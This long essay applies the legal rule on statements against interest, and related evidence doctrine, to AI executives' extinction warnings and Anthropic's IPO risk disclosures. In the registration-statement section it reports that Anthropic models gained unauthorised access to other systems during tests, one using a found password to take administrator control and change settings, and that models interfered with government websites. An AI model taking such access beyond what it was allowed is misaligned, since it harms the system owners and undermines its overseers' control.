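Courts use the rule on statements against interest to test whether a speaker had something to lose. Federal and Californian courts can rarely apply it to executives who are alive and able to testify, but some states are less strict. New Jersey doesn't require the speaker to be unavailable, according to a report by New Jersey Courts, which also calls such statements "inherently trustworthy and reliable". Texas has dropped the requirement too. Elsewhere, a juror or newspaper reader can still use the test to decide how much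 weight a warning deserves.

### Which losses count

The early English judges counted only money and property as something a speaker could lose. In *Higham v. Ridgway* (1808), the parties disagreed about whether a man had been old enough to make a land transaction. The midwife who delivered him had died, but his book recorded the birth and noted that the family had paid the bill. The court accepted the book as evidence of the man's date of birth. By writing "paid", the midwife had given up his claim to the fee, which people don't usually do unless they have been paid.

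In *The Sussex Peerage Case* (1844), the House of Lords decided that fear of prosecution did not make a statement an admission against interest. A son of George III had secretly married Lady Augusta Murray in Rome without the king's consent, so the clergyman who married them risked prosecution. After the prince died, the couple's son claimed his title and offered evidence that the clergyman had admitted performing the ceremony. The Lords refused to consider the admission because it had threatened the clergyman's liberty but not his finances.

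The US Supreme Court took the same view in *Donnelly v. United States* (1913), and kept out a dead man's confession to the murder for which Donnelly had been convicted. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that "no other statement is so much against interest as a confession of murder". The judges were reluctant to admit such confessions because a guilty defendant could find a friend to swear that someone who had since died had confessed to the crime.

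California's Supreme Court abandoned the restriction in 1964. The next year the state's legislature wrote a rule that covers both criminal liability and the risk of "hatred, ridicule, or social disgrace in the community". Texas has a similar provision, which Open Casebook's *803(24): Statements Against Interest* reproduces. In 1975 Congress included criminal liability in the rule for federal courts but left out disgrace.

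The relevant risks for an executive who predicts extinction are financial loss, civil liability and, under California's hearsay rule, ridicule, since the prediction isn't a confession to a crime. Ridicule was probably the most likely of these in 2015, when Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That risk is smaller now that so many people share the fear.

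The risk of civil liability has grown. Nobody was going to sue Altman in 2015 over a blog post about superhuman machines. But Florida's attorney general quoted his warnings in a complaint in June 2026, and other plaintiffs have followed, so an executive who repeats such a warning today knows that a lawyer may read it to a jury. The lawsuits may make new warnings more credible, but not old ones, because a statement is against interest only if it put the speaker at risk when it was made.

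### One remark at a time

The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A deputy sheriff stopped a rental car for weaving and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. The driver, Reginald Harris, told a federal agent that he had got the drugs from a Cuban, that they belonged to Fredel Williamson, and that he was supposed to leave them in a dumpster that night. When the agent began arranging a delivery under surveillance, Harris said he had made up the Cuban and the dumpster. He now said he had been driving the cocaine to Atlanta for Williamson, who was travelling ahead in another car and had turned round in time to see the police search.

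Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, even after the judge held him in contempt. The judge let the agent repeat everything Harris had said, reasoning that the confession clearly incriminated Harris. The jury convicted Williamson.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Supreme Court, said that the trial judge should have examined each remark in the confession and admitted only those that individually hurt Harris. She wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Harris gave up his only possible defence when he said he knew about the cocaine, but he lost very little by naming Williamson. He may have hoped to gain from it, since minor players in a conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help to catch the major ones.

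A judge also has to look at the circumstances. O'Connor pointed out that "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment" is against the speaker's interest if it will help the police find a murder weapon, even though it isn't a confession.

The justices disagreed about how strict to be. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three others would have excluded everything Harris said, because he had mixed the damaging parts so thoroughly with attempts to shift the blame. Anthony Kennedy and two others would have admitted neutral remarks made alongside a damaging one, as the older courts did. In *Higham*, the parties wanted a birthday from a midwife's book, though he lost nothing by writing it down. Alexi's *In what circumstances will a declaration be admissible?* quotes a later English judge who took the case to cover "all incidental facts" in such a record. Federal judges can no longer admit incidental facts so freely,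 and California's Supreme Court had adopted much the same limit in 1975.

O'Connor's method works well on AI companies' warnings, which often come with more flattering claims. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. In it, Anthropic says that AI may be among the most "potentially dangerous technologies in human history" and that it is building AI anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

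Admitting that its product may be dangerous could hurt Anthropic. The rest of the statement gives people a reason to prefer Anthropic to its competitors, and a listener who believes it more readily because it follows an admission is making the mistake O'Connor described. Even the admission is partly a boast, since Anthropic also calls the technology "world-altering".

### Liggett breaks ranks

A remark can both hurt and help the person who makes it. Kennedy quoted the evidence scholar Charles McCormick on this problem. McCormick thought a judge should exclude a damaging statement if the speaker had some other motive "which was likely to lead him to misrepresent the facts".

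Under this test, a speaker's gain counts against a statement only if it could have given the speaker a reason to lie. Kennedy mentioned people who confess to clear their consciences. The relief they gain gives them no reason to lie, but a promise of leniency may give a suspect one. Kennedy noted that some courts had excluded confessions made after prosecutors promised to drop charges, while others had admitted confessions by suspects who had no deal and knew they could stay silent.

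*Perils of the Rulemaking Process* (Tague, 1981) lists three ways to decide whether a statement is against interest: by the plain meaning of the words, their effect in litigation, or the speaker's motive for telling the truth. These tests can give different answers, as they do for a concession a cigarette company made in 1997.

Liggett was the smallest of the major American cigarette makers, with about 2 percent of the market. In March 1997 it settled lawsuits brought by 22 states. It publicly acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer, and that the industry had aimed its marketing at people under 18. It also agreed to hand over documents and help the states against the other manufacturers. In return for $25 million and a quarter of Liggett's pretax profits for 25 years, the states dropped their claims. This was not much money, because Liggett made little profit.

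Liggett's statement was, by its plain meaning, about as damaging as any a cigarette company could make. It helped individual smokers who wanted to sue Liggett, but it also rid the company of state lawsuits that could have bankrupted it. The company's motive was mainly survival. Its break with the industry helped it again in the federal racketeering case of 2006, when Judge Kessler found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy, and she left it out of her orders against the other companies.

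McCormick's question is whether that motive was likely to make Liggett misrepresent the facts. It may have had that effect when Liggett described its competitors, since the states wanted evidence against them and Liggett was in much the same position as Harris. But Liggett had no need to invent a link between smoking and lung cancer, because doctors had established it decades earlier. Their research is a much better reason to believe Liggett's concession than the sacrifice the company supposedly made.

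Amodei's complaint in September that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks may well be accurate, but he lost little by making it, because he heads a company that markets itself on its candour. Liggett's remarks about its competitors have the same weakness.

### Altman before OpenAI

In February 2015, when Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. He had no AI company of his own whose customers or investors he might frighten. Some researchers would have thought him eccentric, but Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk had all said something similar in the previous few months.

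Altman did benefit later. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December, and their fear of what others might build helped attract researchers and donors. If Altman was already planning such an organisation in February, the blog post made it easier to launch, but there doesn't seem to be good public evidence that he was.

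Altman had almost nothing to lose by writing the post, so it is not a statement against interest. It is still fairly good evidence of what he thought, because he had no motive to lie, much like a stranger giving directions. But advocates usually make the more dramatic argument that he spoke even though it hurt him.

Altman had much more to lose by May 2023, when he was running OpenAI, and that may be why he left extinction out of his Senate testimony. He can't have expected to lose an enormous amount by mentioning it, though, because two weeks later he signed the public statement about extinction.

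### Amodei's 25 percent

Amodei had a lot of money at stake when he gave his estimate on 17 September 2025. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors at a valuation of $183 billion. Those investors could easily have found out that in 2023 he had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, so he had good evidence that such estimates did not deter investors.

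The political risk was more serious. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had criticised Amodei in June, the Trump administration disliked most proposals to regulate AI, and Amodei was speaking in Washington. A reasonable person in his position would have expected to annoy some officials, but it is harder to say that he should have foreseen how hostile they would become. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make him the face of AI "doomerism", but that was a year later and followed many other statements, so a court applying the rule would largely ignore it.

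How much a speaker stands to lose by a remark also depends on what else he could have said. The interviewer had asked Amodei for a number in front of an audience. Refusing would have looked evasive because he had answered before. A much lower figure would have contradicted his earlier one and irritated employees who were more worried than he was. Repeating roughly what he had said in 2023 was probably the easiest course. He did choose the top of his old range, which is slight evidence that he was being candid, or perhaps that he had a sense of what an audience would remember.

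In *Williamson v. United States*, Justice O'Connor wrote that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the remarks that are themselves against the speaker's interest, not everything said alongside them. She would therefore have separated Dario Amodei's 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" from the 75 percent chance he gave that they would go "really, really well". The second figure was clearly not against his interest.

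None of this suggests that Amodei made up the number. He had given similar ones for two years, and his company publishes a great deal of research on the dangers he describes. That consistency is much better evidence of his sincerity than anything he gave up by stating the number on stage.

### The registration statement

Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes its planned initial public offering, or first sale of shares to the public, as possibly the largest in history. A company going public must tell investors about important risks under the heading "risk factors".

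The risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing fill 93 of its 335 pages, while those in the filing for Musk's SpaceX fill 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's disclosures run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length is a poor measure of alarm, however, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum, which isn't known for predicting catastrophe, used 50,400 words.

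ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the most quoted passage in full, and it is more cautious than the headlines. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. It gives no probability and, in that sentence, reports the concerns without quite adopting them.

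Securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason to include the passage. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue a company if its registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If Anthropic had left out catastrophic risk and one of its models had then caused a disaster, shareholders who lost money would have quoted Amodei's 25 percent and asked why the company had told a conference audience but not its investors. The State of AI, a news site, similarly argued that a filing that played down the danger would have contradicted the post by Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who had spoken publicly under his own name.

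Anthropic takes much less legal risk by sounding too gloomy than by sounding too optimistic. An investor who bought shares after reading that the product might threaten humanity can't easily complain that the warning was exaggerated. So a company's lawyers would probably recommend the passage whether its executives feared extinction or dismissed the idea. That makes the passage weaker evidence that Anthropic fears extinction than almost anything Amodei has said aloud.

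Other parts of the document are better evidence. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to obtain administrator access and changed the system's settings. ABC News quotes Anthropic as writing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have already bypassed its safeguards.

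These statements describe things that have already happened, and they could frighten customers and help someone sue Anthropic. But the company had little choice about making them. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over reports that described security failures as hypothetical after the company had found a flaw in its social network. A disclosure made under legal pressure can still be reliable, because Anthropic can check its own records and can be liable if it gets the facts wrong.

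The warning about insurance, which the San Francisco plaintiffs cite, is an ordinary commercial admission. If the world's insurers couldn't cover a catastrophe, shareholders could lose their entire investment, and a company that wants their money would rather not have to tell them so.

Anthropic also makes the danger part of its appeal. Ortutay quotes a letter to prospective shareholders in which the founders write that they started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". An investor who takes the danger seriously has a reason to fund Anthropic rather than a more careless company.

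### What the September warnings cost

The best evidence that speaking out can be expensive comes from September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google in federal court. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that lowers the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Plaintiffs who win damages in a federal antitrust case can collect three times their loss, so the companies could owe a great deal.

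The executives knew about this danger when they spoke. Amodei wrote that the government might need to issue "a narrow waiver" for conversations about safety. Altman went further and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. His remark is probably the closest any of the executives has publicly come to a traditional statement against interest, because it could expose his company to a large civil judgment.

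Altman's remark is damaging as evidence that competitors agreed to something, but not as evidence that AI is dangerous. Under O'Connor's method, a judge would separate "we will slow down together" from "because AI could escape our control", and the second part helps the companies because anyone accused of an illegal agreement wants a respectable reason for it. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as an excuse in 1978, when engineers used it to defend a ban on competitive bidding, but it still sounds more respectable than a wish to spend less on computers. A joint slowdown might also save the companies money, which would give them a motive unrelated to fear.

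The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't dispute the danger. He told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private companies controlled its safety through agreements among themselves.

Political losses are harder to measure. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that remarks by its executives "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Anthropic says the consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and trouble over employees' visas. This is a risk factor too, so Anthropic had the usual reason to include it. But some of the criticism has already happened, and anyone can check that. Anthropic also says it expects to go on speaking out, which would make sense whether it believes its warnings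 or finds them useful.

In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) found that even politicians who like AI wished its leaders would talk less about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei in October to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". According to the Associated Press, Trump had rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

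But some of the hostility has other causes. Officials told Curi they were angry because Amodei had attended a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had interfered with government websites. Anthropic's long fight with the Pentagon also had little to do with Amodei's views on extinction. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the fight began when the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

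The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is similarly ambiguous. The commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company's filing became public. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that this appeared to confirm the company's prediction of unequal treatment. But the commission is investigating safety incidents and possible harm to consumers, and it has also demanded documents from OpenAI and testimony from people at other, unnamed AI companies.

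Anthropic has gained from its reputation as well. Lansing argues that support for safety and regulation is part of its brand, and notes that it opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and endorsed a much weaker one, SB 53, the next year. Lansing leaves out a later letter in which Anthropic said that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Still, a company that legislators regard as the responsible one is likely to have some influence over what they pass. It can also recruit researchers who would feel uneasy working elsewhere.

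Warning about AI seems to have started hurting Anthropic in 2026, mostly because of politics, and probably did it little harm before then. The harm hasn't stopped the company from attempting one of the largest share sales ever.

### An illustrative calculation

A warning is good evidence of sincerity only if people who don't believe it would seldom give it. In a hypothetical group of 200 executives, 100 sincerely believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 60 of them say so in public. If executives have something to lose by giving a warning, perhaps only 10 of the other 100 will give one. Then 60 of the 70 people who give warnings are sincere, so a listener should be about 86 percent confident that each speaker means it.

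Now suppose that warnings attract investors and favourable laws, so 40 percent of the unbelievers give them too. Then 100 people give warnings, and 60 of them are sincere, so the listener should be only 60 percent confident that a warning is sincere. If unbelievers were just as likely as believers to give warnings, the listener would learn nothing from hearing one, and the figure would stay at 50 percent.

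The answer depends on the ratio between the two rates. If only 6 percent of believers and 1 percent of unbelievers spoke up, it would still be 86 percent. So advocates can make their case even if most frightened executives stay silent, as long as they show that executives who aren't frightened rarely pretend to be.

The behaviour of other large technology companies gives them some support. If talk of extinction were an easy way to sell AI, more companies would presumably try it. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world while Huang was dismissing such talk, and Zuckerberg has never voiced much more than "concerns". That suggests 40 percent is too high for technology executives in general, though it may not be for the head of a company that has built its reputation on safety, just as Volvo had more reason than most carmakers to talk about crashes.

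The ratio also differs between warnings. It is probably close to one for the passage about existential risk in Anthropic's registration statement, because the lawyers would have wanted the passage either way. It is likely to be much higher for an employee like Hubinger, who contradicted his employer's more reassuring account shortly before the company tried to sell shares.

Advocates should also be careful about adding up warnings. If one warning raises the odds that the speaker is sincere from even to six to one (about 86 percent), a second raises them to 36 to one (about 97 percent) only if it is independent of the first. An executive who had a reason to fake a warning in 2023 probably still had it in 2025, so ten interviews with Amodei may be little better evidence of his sincerity than two or three. Warnings from people with different incentives add more evidence, such as one from Altman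 before he had a company and one from a researcher who has just left his job. These percentages measure only the chance that the speaker believes the warning, which could still be a bad forecast.

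## Whether sincere belief makes a forecast reliable

Even if Amodei sincerely believes his 25 percent figure, how much a listener can learn about AI from it depends on where it came from. Courts face the same problem with ordinary witnesses, many of whom sincerely believe things that aren't true, and evidence scholars have worked out which doubts about a witness each legal safeguard removes.

### From words to belief to fact

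Edmund Morgan's "Hearsay Dangers and the Application of the Hearsay Concept" (1948) identifies four dangers in relying on what someone says. The speaker may have misperceived the event, may misremember it, may be lying, or may use words that the listener understands differently. Tribe's *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974) arranges these dangers on a triangle whose corners are the speaker's words, the speaker's belief, and the fact. A juror who uses the words as proof of the fact must first infer the belief from the words, then infer the fact from the belief. The first inference can fail because the juror misunderstands the words or the speaker doesn't mean them. The second can fail because the speaker misperceived or misremembered the event.

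Tribe's example is a 1971 nuclear test on the Alaskan island of Amchitka. James Schlesinger, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. Anyone who uses the trip as proof that the test was safe has to assume that Schlesinger thought it was safe and that he was right. Tribe doubted both assumptions. Schlesinger was apparently trying to calm the public, so the trip may not have shown what he thought, and he may have forgotten or misread some of the data.

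The bomb went off that November without causing the tidal wave that protesters had feared. Schlesinger had staked more on his opinion than any AI executive has staked on a warning, but even that is evidence only of what he believed, not of whether he was right.

The federal drafters thought that sincerity was merely an aspect of perception, memory and narration, according to their notes, printed by the U.S. Government Publishing Office. It helps to consider sincerity separately for executives' warnings, because speaking against one's interest mainly removes doubts about sincerity. The evidence scholar Wigmore went slightly further, writing in a passage quoted in *People v. Edwards* that a statement of fact against one's interest is "unlikely to be deliberately false or heedlessly incorrect". The claim about heedless errors seems fair for many statements, since a person will probably check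 something damaging before admitting it, but this helps only if there is something to check.

### A debt and a forecast

The classic statement against interest is "I owe him money". The speaker took part in the loan, probably remembers it, and may have a record of it. The words are hard to misunderstand. Once a listener has ruled out lying, they have little left to doubt, which is why the rule works so well for debts.

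"There is a 25 percent chance that things go really, really badly" differs from a borrower's admission of a loan. The loan causes the borrower to believe in it, but a future catastrophe can't cause anyone to believe in it now. The speaker's belief is connected to the event only if the speaker has reasoned well from things that exist today, such as test results, the pace of progress and theories about how machines learn. Errors of perception and memory are still possible, since the speaker may misread the tests or remember mainly the alarming ones. The reasoning may also be bad, and speaking against their own interest doesn't improve it.

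A lawyer might answer that Amodei has first-hand knowledge of his own belief. Under Federal Rule 803(3), a court may hear a person's statement of a present feeling, intention or other state of mind, but not a statement of belief offered to prove the fact believed. In terms of Tribe's triangle, a juror may infer the speaker's belief from the statement, but may not go on to infer the fact from the belief. The drafters explained that without this limit the exception would virtually destroy the hearsay rule, because almost any statement about the world can be recast as a statement about what the speaker believes.

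The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Shepard v. United States* (1933). An army doctor's wife, who was ill, told her nurse, "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me." The Court overturned his murder conviction because the jury had heard the remark as proof that he had done it. Prosecutors had first offered it as a dying declaration, which courts admit partly because they presume that people who expect to die don't lie. Justice Benjamin Cardozo found that the remark didn't qualify because she had not given up hope of recovery. He added that a dying person must also have had some opportunity to know the facts, not just a suspicion.

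The drafters kept the requirement of first-hand knowledge for all the hearsay exceptions in Rules 803 and 804, and noted that the statement itself or the circumstances may show that knowledge. The party admission rule has no such requirement, as the wolf case showed, but jurors who hear Amodei's 25 percent forecast under that rule still have to decide what he could have known.

### What an expert would have to show

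Courts hear opinions about things nobody has witnessed, usually from experts. Under Federal Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, it rests on enough facts or data, and the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. In a later case, it said that a judge needn't admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

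California's leading case, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), concerned a forecast. A small maker of dental implants said that the university had spoiled a clinical trial of its product. The company's best annual profit was about $101,000. Its expert predicted that, with a proper trial, it would have become one of the world's leading implant companies, and he estimated its lost profits at roughly $220 million to $1.2 billion. The trial judge excluded the prediction as speculation, and the state's Supreme Court agreed. The expert had compared the company with the industry's largest firms because he thought it was similarly innovative, but he had no good way to show that innovation would have produced such profits.

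If a plaintiff hired a computer scientist to tell a jury that there was a 25 percent chance of disaster, the judge would ask how the scientist had calculated it. The judge wouldn't ask that about Amodei's own 25 percent estimate if it were offered against Anthropic. Amodei has written at length about particular dangers, but when he gave the number on stage he didn't explain how those dangers add up to 25 percent rather than 5 or 50.

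Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, made a well-known attempt at such a calculation in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021). He divided the argument for catastrophe into six steps. The first was that people could build sufficiently advanced AI by 2070, and the last was that losing power to it would be a catastrophe for humanity. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, at 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. The product is about 5 percent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

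Carlsmith's method lets readers see where he might be wrong, which is a large improvement on a bare number. But the six inputs are still his judgments, and the result is very sensitive to them. Raising every step from 60 to 80 percent raises the overall probability from slightly less than 5 percent to 26 percent. Two careful people could differ modestly at each step and end up as far apart as Carlsmith's first estimate and Amodei's.

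Nobody can measure the error rate of extinction forecasts. The psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) described expertise as the perceived correlation between what a source reports and what later checks find. Their example is a doctor whose diagnoses often match post-mortem findings. They treated bias separately, as a source's tendency to report too high or too low. An admission against interest reassures a listener about one sort of bias, but it doesn't provide a record of accurate forecasts.

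The nearest substitute is a record on easier questions about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions, estimated the risk of human extinction. The median specialist gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing it by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at about 2 percent and the specialists at about 9 percent, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

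People who expected rapid AI progress have been right more often than people with better general forecasting records, so an executive who predicted the progress of the last few years deserves some extra credence about the next few. But predicting how capable AI will become is a different skill from predicting what it will do to people, and an executive who has been right about capabilities for years may still be badly wrong about their effects.

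### Altman's joke

Before judging whether a belief is reliable, readers have to infer it from the speaker's words, which can be ambiguous. Altman's 2015 line about the end of the world is the best example. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other San Francisco plaintiffs quote him as saying that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and put his remark about great companies in a separate sentence. ControlAI's version joins the two with "but", which makes the line sound much more like a joke because the remark about companies becomes the punchline.

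Taken literally, "probably most likely" means more than 50 percent. Altman is unlikely to have meant that, because he wrote in a blog post in February that year that an engineered virus was more certain to happen than a disaster from machine intelligence. He might have been joking without any serious belief behind it, or he might have joked about something that did frighten him. In the second case, the remark is evidence of fear but not of any particular probability. The blog post is better evidence of the fear because it wasn't a joke.

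Federal Rule of Evidence 106, the completeness rule, addresses part of this difficulty. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can require that the jury hear, at the same time, any other part that in fairness belongs with it. Since December 2023, the rule has also covered unrecorded conversations and allowed the missing part in even if it is hearsay. OpenAI could therefore put the rest of Altman's exchange before the jury, although it normally can't offer its own leaders' statements to prove they are true. Section 356 of California's Evidence Code is a similar rule.

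The completeness rule lets in more of the speaker's words, but whether a remark was a joke often depends on the tone of voice. Temple Law School's *Hearsay*, a guide for trial lawyers, points out that jurors can't tell whether an absent speaker spoke clearly unless there is a recording. A recording of Altman's remark would also let them hear whether the audience laughed. Altman himself could testify about what he meant, though by now he has strong reasons to say he was joking.

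### Whether audiences give such speakers too much credit

Jurors and newspaper readers may go straight from "he had no reason to say it" to "it must be true". Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have studied speakers who argue against their apparent interests.

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams described a well-known experiment in "On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator" (1966). People read a newspaper interview in which either a convicted drug dealer, Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, or a respected public official argued for tougher or more lenient courts. Napolitano persuaded nobody when he argued for leniency, and may have pushed readers slightly the other way. When he argued for toughness, he was about as persuasive as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology textbook, uses the result to illustrate that people trust speakers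 who have nothing to gain. But the readers seem to have treated Napolitano's apparent honesty as a reason to accept his policy, even though he had no special knowledge of whether tougher courts reduce crime.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) summarises a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated a speaker's honesty from his knowledge. The subjects read about a company that was polluting a town's river. It could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor argued for the environmental side. Some subjects learned that he had previously worked with environmentalists or with industry, which gave them a reason to think his view of the issue was one-sided. Others learned that he was speaking to company workers, or to environmentalists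 and businesspeople who depended on tourism, which gave them a reason to think he might be flattering his audience.

When the lawyer told an audience what it wanted to hear, the subjects thought he was insincere and gave his opinion little weight. When he said what they expected from his background, they thought he was sincere but still found him less persuasive than a lawyer whose background suggested he would say the opposite. According to Wood, their judgment that he was sincere "did not imply a valid position", because they thought his view of reality was biased. So people can tell a sincere speaker from a reliable one, at least when they know enough about the speaker's past.

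The second kind of bias probably matters more for AI executives. Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they already feared what AI might do, and they have spent years among colleagues who share that fear. Their warnings may therefore be entirely sincere, and a listener who asks only whether they are trying to sell something would miss the bias. The bias doesn't mean they are wrong, since people who take a danger seriously also study it more.

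The lawyers who defied expectations were more persuasive because the subjects could find no bias to explain what they said, and so concluded that the facts explained it. That inference is sound only if the speaker had access to the facts. Wood also expected the persuasive effect to fail when the speaker's position was very far from the listener's, and designed an experiment on pornography restrictions to test this. If she was right, a prediction that everyone will die may be too extreme for the speaker's apparent candour to make it much more persuasive to people who find the idea absurd.

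Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested the false rumour that President Obama's health law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. Nearly 1,600 people took part online in May 2010. A control group read nothing. The others read the rumour alone, the rumour with a correction from medical and retirees' organisations, or the rumour with that correction and a further quotation from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman. The Republican was the unlikely source because his party opposed the law.

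Of the people who read the Republican's correction, 58 percent rejected the rumour, compared with 50 percent of the control group. But the three corrections did not differ significantly in the full sample. The Republican's correction did somewhat better among the 876 people who had passed two tests of attention, but its advantage over the Democrat's was still not statistically significant. When Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive people again about a week later, the rejection rate among those who had read the Republican's correction had fallen by about 10 percentage points, and the groups no longer differed significantly.

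The advantage of an unlikely source looks modest and short-lived in this experiment. The Republican senator, John Isakson, had also helped to draft the provision that the rumour was about, so he knew what it said and people were right to believe him. AI executives who predict extinction have no such text to check their forecasts against.

None of these studies shows that audiences give too much credit to forecasts, because none used forecasts that anyone could later check. *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015) concluded that jurors handle hearsay better than lawmakers fear. Mock jurors read about a hypothetical criminal case in which the evidence sometimes had a flaw, such as poor perception or memory. They discounted flawed hearsay about equally whether the flaw lay with the absent speaker or with the witness in court. In a second study, they discounted a prosecutor's case more steeply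 when it relied on longer chains of people repeating one another. If that holds for forecasts, a defence lawyer can expect jurors to take it into account when told that the 25 percent has no published calculation behind it.

### How far a warning should move a reader

A reader who thinks a forecaster is sincere but fallible can average the forecaster's estimate with their own. Suppose the reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent (19 to 1 against) and a well-informed executive puts it at 25 percent (3 to 1 against). Forecasters often average the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, instead of the percentages. They do this so that a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts about as much as a rise from 33 to 50 percent, since both roughly double the odds.

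If the reader gives the two estimates equal weight, the average is about 7.5 to 1 against, or 12 percent. If the executive's estimate gets one-fifth of the weight, the average is about 13 to 1 against, or 7 percent. The reader would need good reasons to weight them equally, such as the executive's access to unpublished tests or a strong record of predicting AI's progress. Not being able to see how the executive arrived at the number is a reason to give it less weight.

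Doubts about an executive's sincerity have a fairly small effect on a reader's estimate. Suppose the reader gives a sincere executive's forecast the same weight as their own and ignores an insincere one. The chance of sincerity was 60 percent for the hypothetical executive who profited from warnings and 86 percent for the one who didn't. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one raises the reader's final estimate only from 9 to about 11 percent. The reader's judgment of how much a sincere executive knows can change the estimate more, though advocates and critics have argued much more about sincerity.

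Adding more executives' forecasts raises the estimate further, but often by less than it seems. If three executives each say 25 percent and the reader gives every estimate equal weight, including their own, the result is 17 percent. That is reasonable if the three reached their estimates separately. But leaders of AI companies read the same papers, hire from one another and have argued about these dangers together for years, so three of them may provide little more evidence than one. The reader may also have heard their views before settling on 5 percent, and would then be counting them twice.

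The calculation also works only if everyone is estimating the same event. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can't sensibly average that with Amodei's 25 percent, which could also cover lesser disasters.

### Evidence from elsewhere

The other way to test a belief is to look for evidence that doesn't come from the believer. Federal courts now have to do this for some statements against interest. Since December 2024, *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* has required judges in criminal cases to weigh any evidence that supports or undermines a statement exposing an absent speaker to criminal liability. Some courts had previously refused to consider anything except the statement and the circumstances in which the speaker made it. The committee that wrote the amendment gave the example of a person who confesses to a crime that someone else is charged with. The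 judge must now consider evidence that the person was near the scene, as well as the person's likely motives for confessing.

The amendment doesn't apply to civil suits like those against the AI companies. But it is a sensible model for judging a warning, because under it even a confession damaging to the speaker may still need supporting evidence. For an executive's forecast, the equivalent of evidence placing someone near the scene would be evidence for the steps that lead to catastrophe. AI would have to become much more capable, pursue ends nobody intended, escape its developers' control, and be able to do enormous harm.

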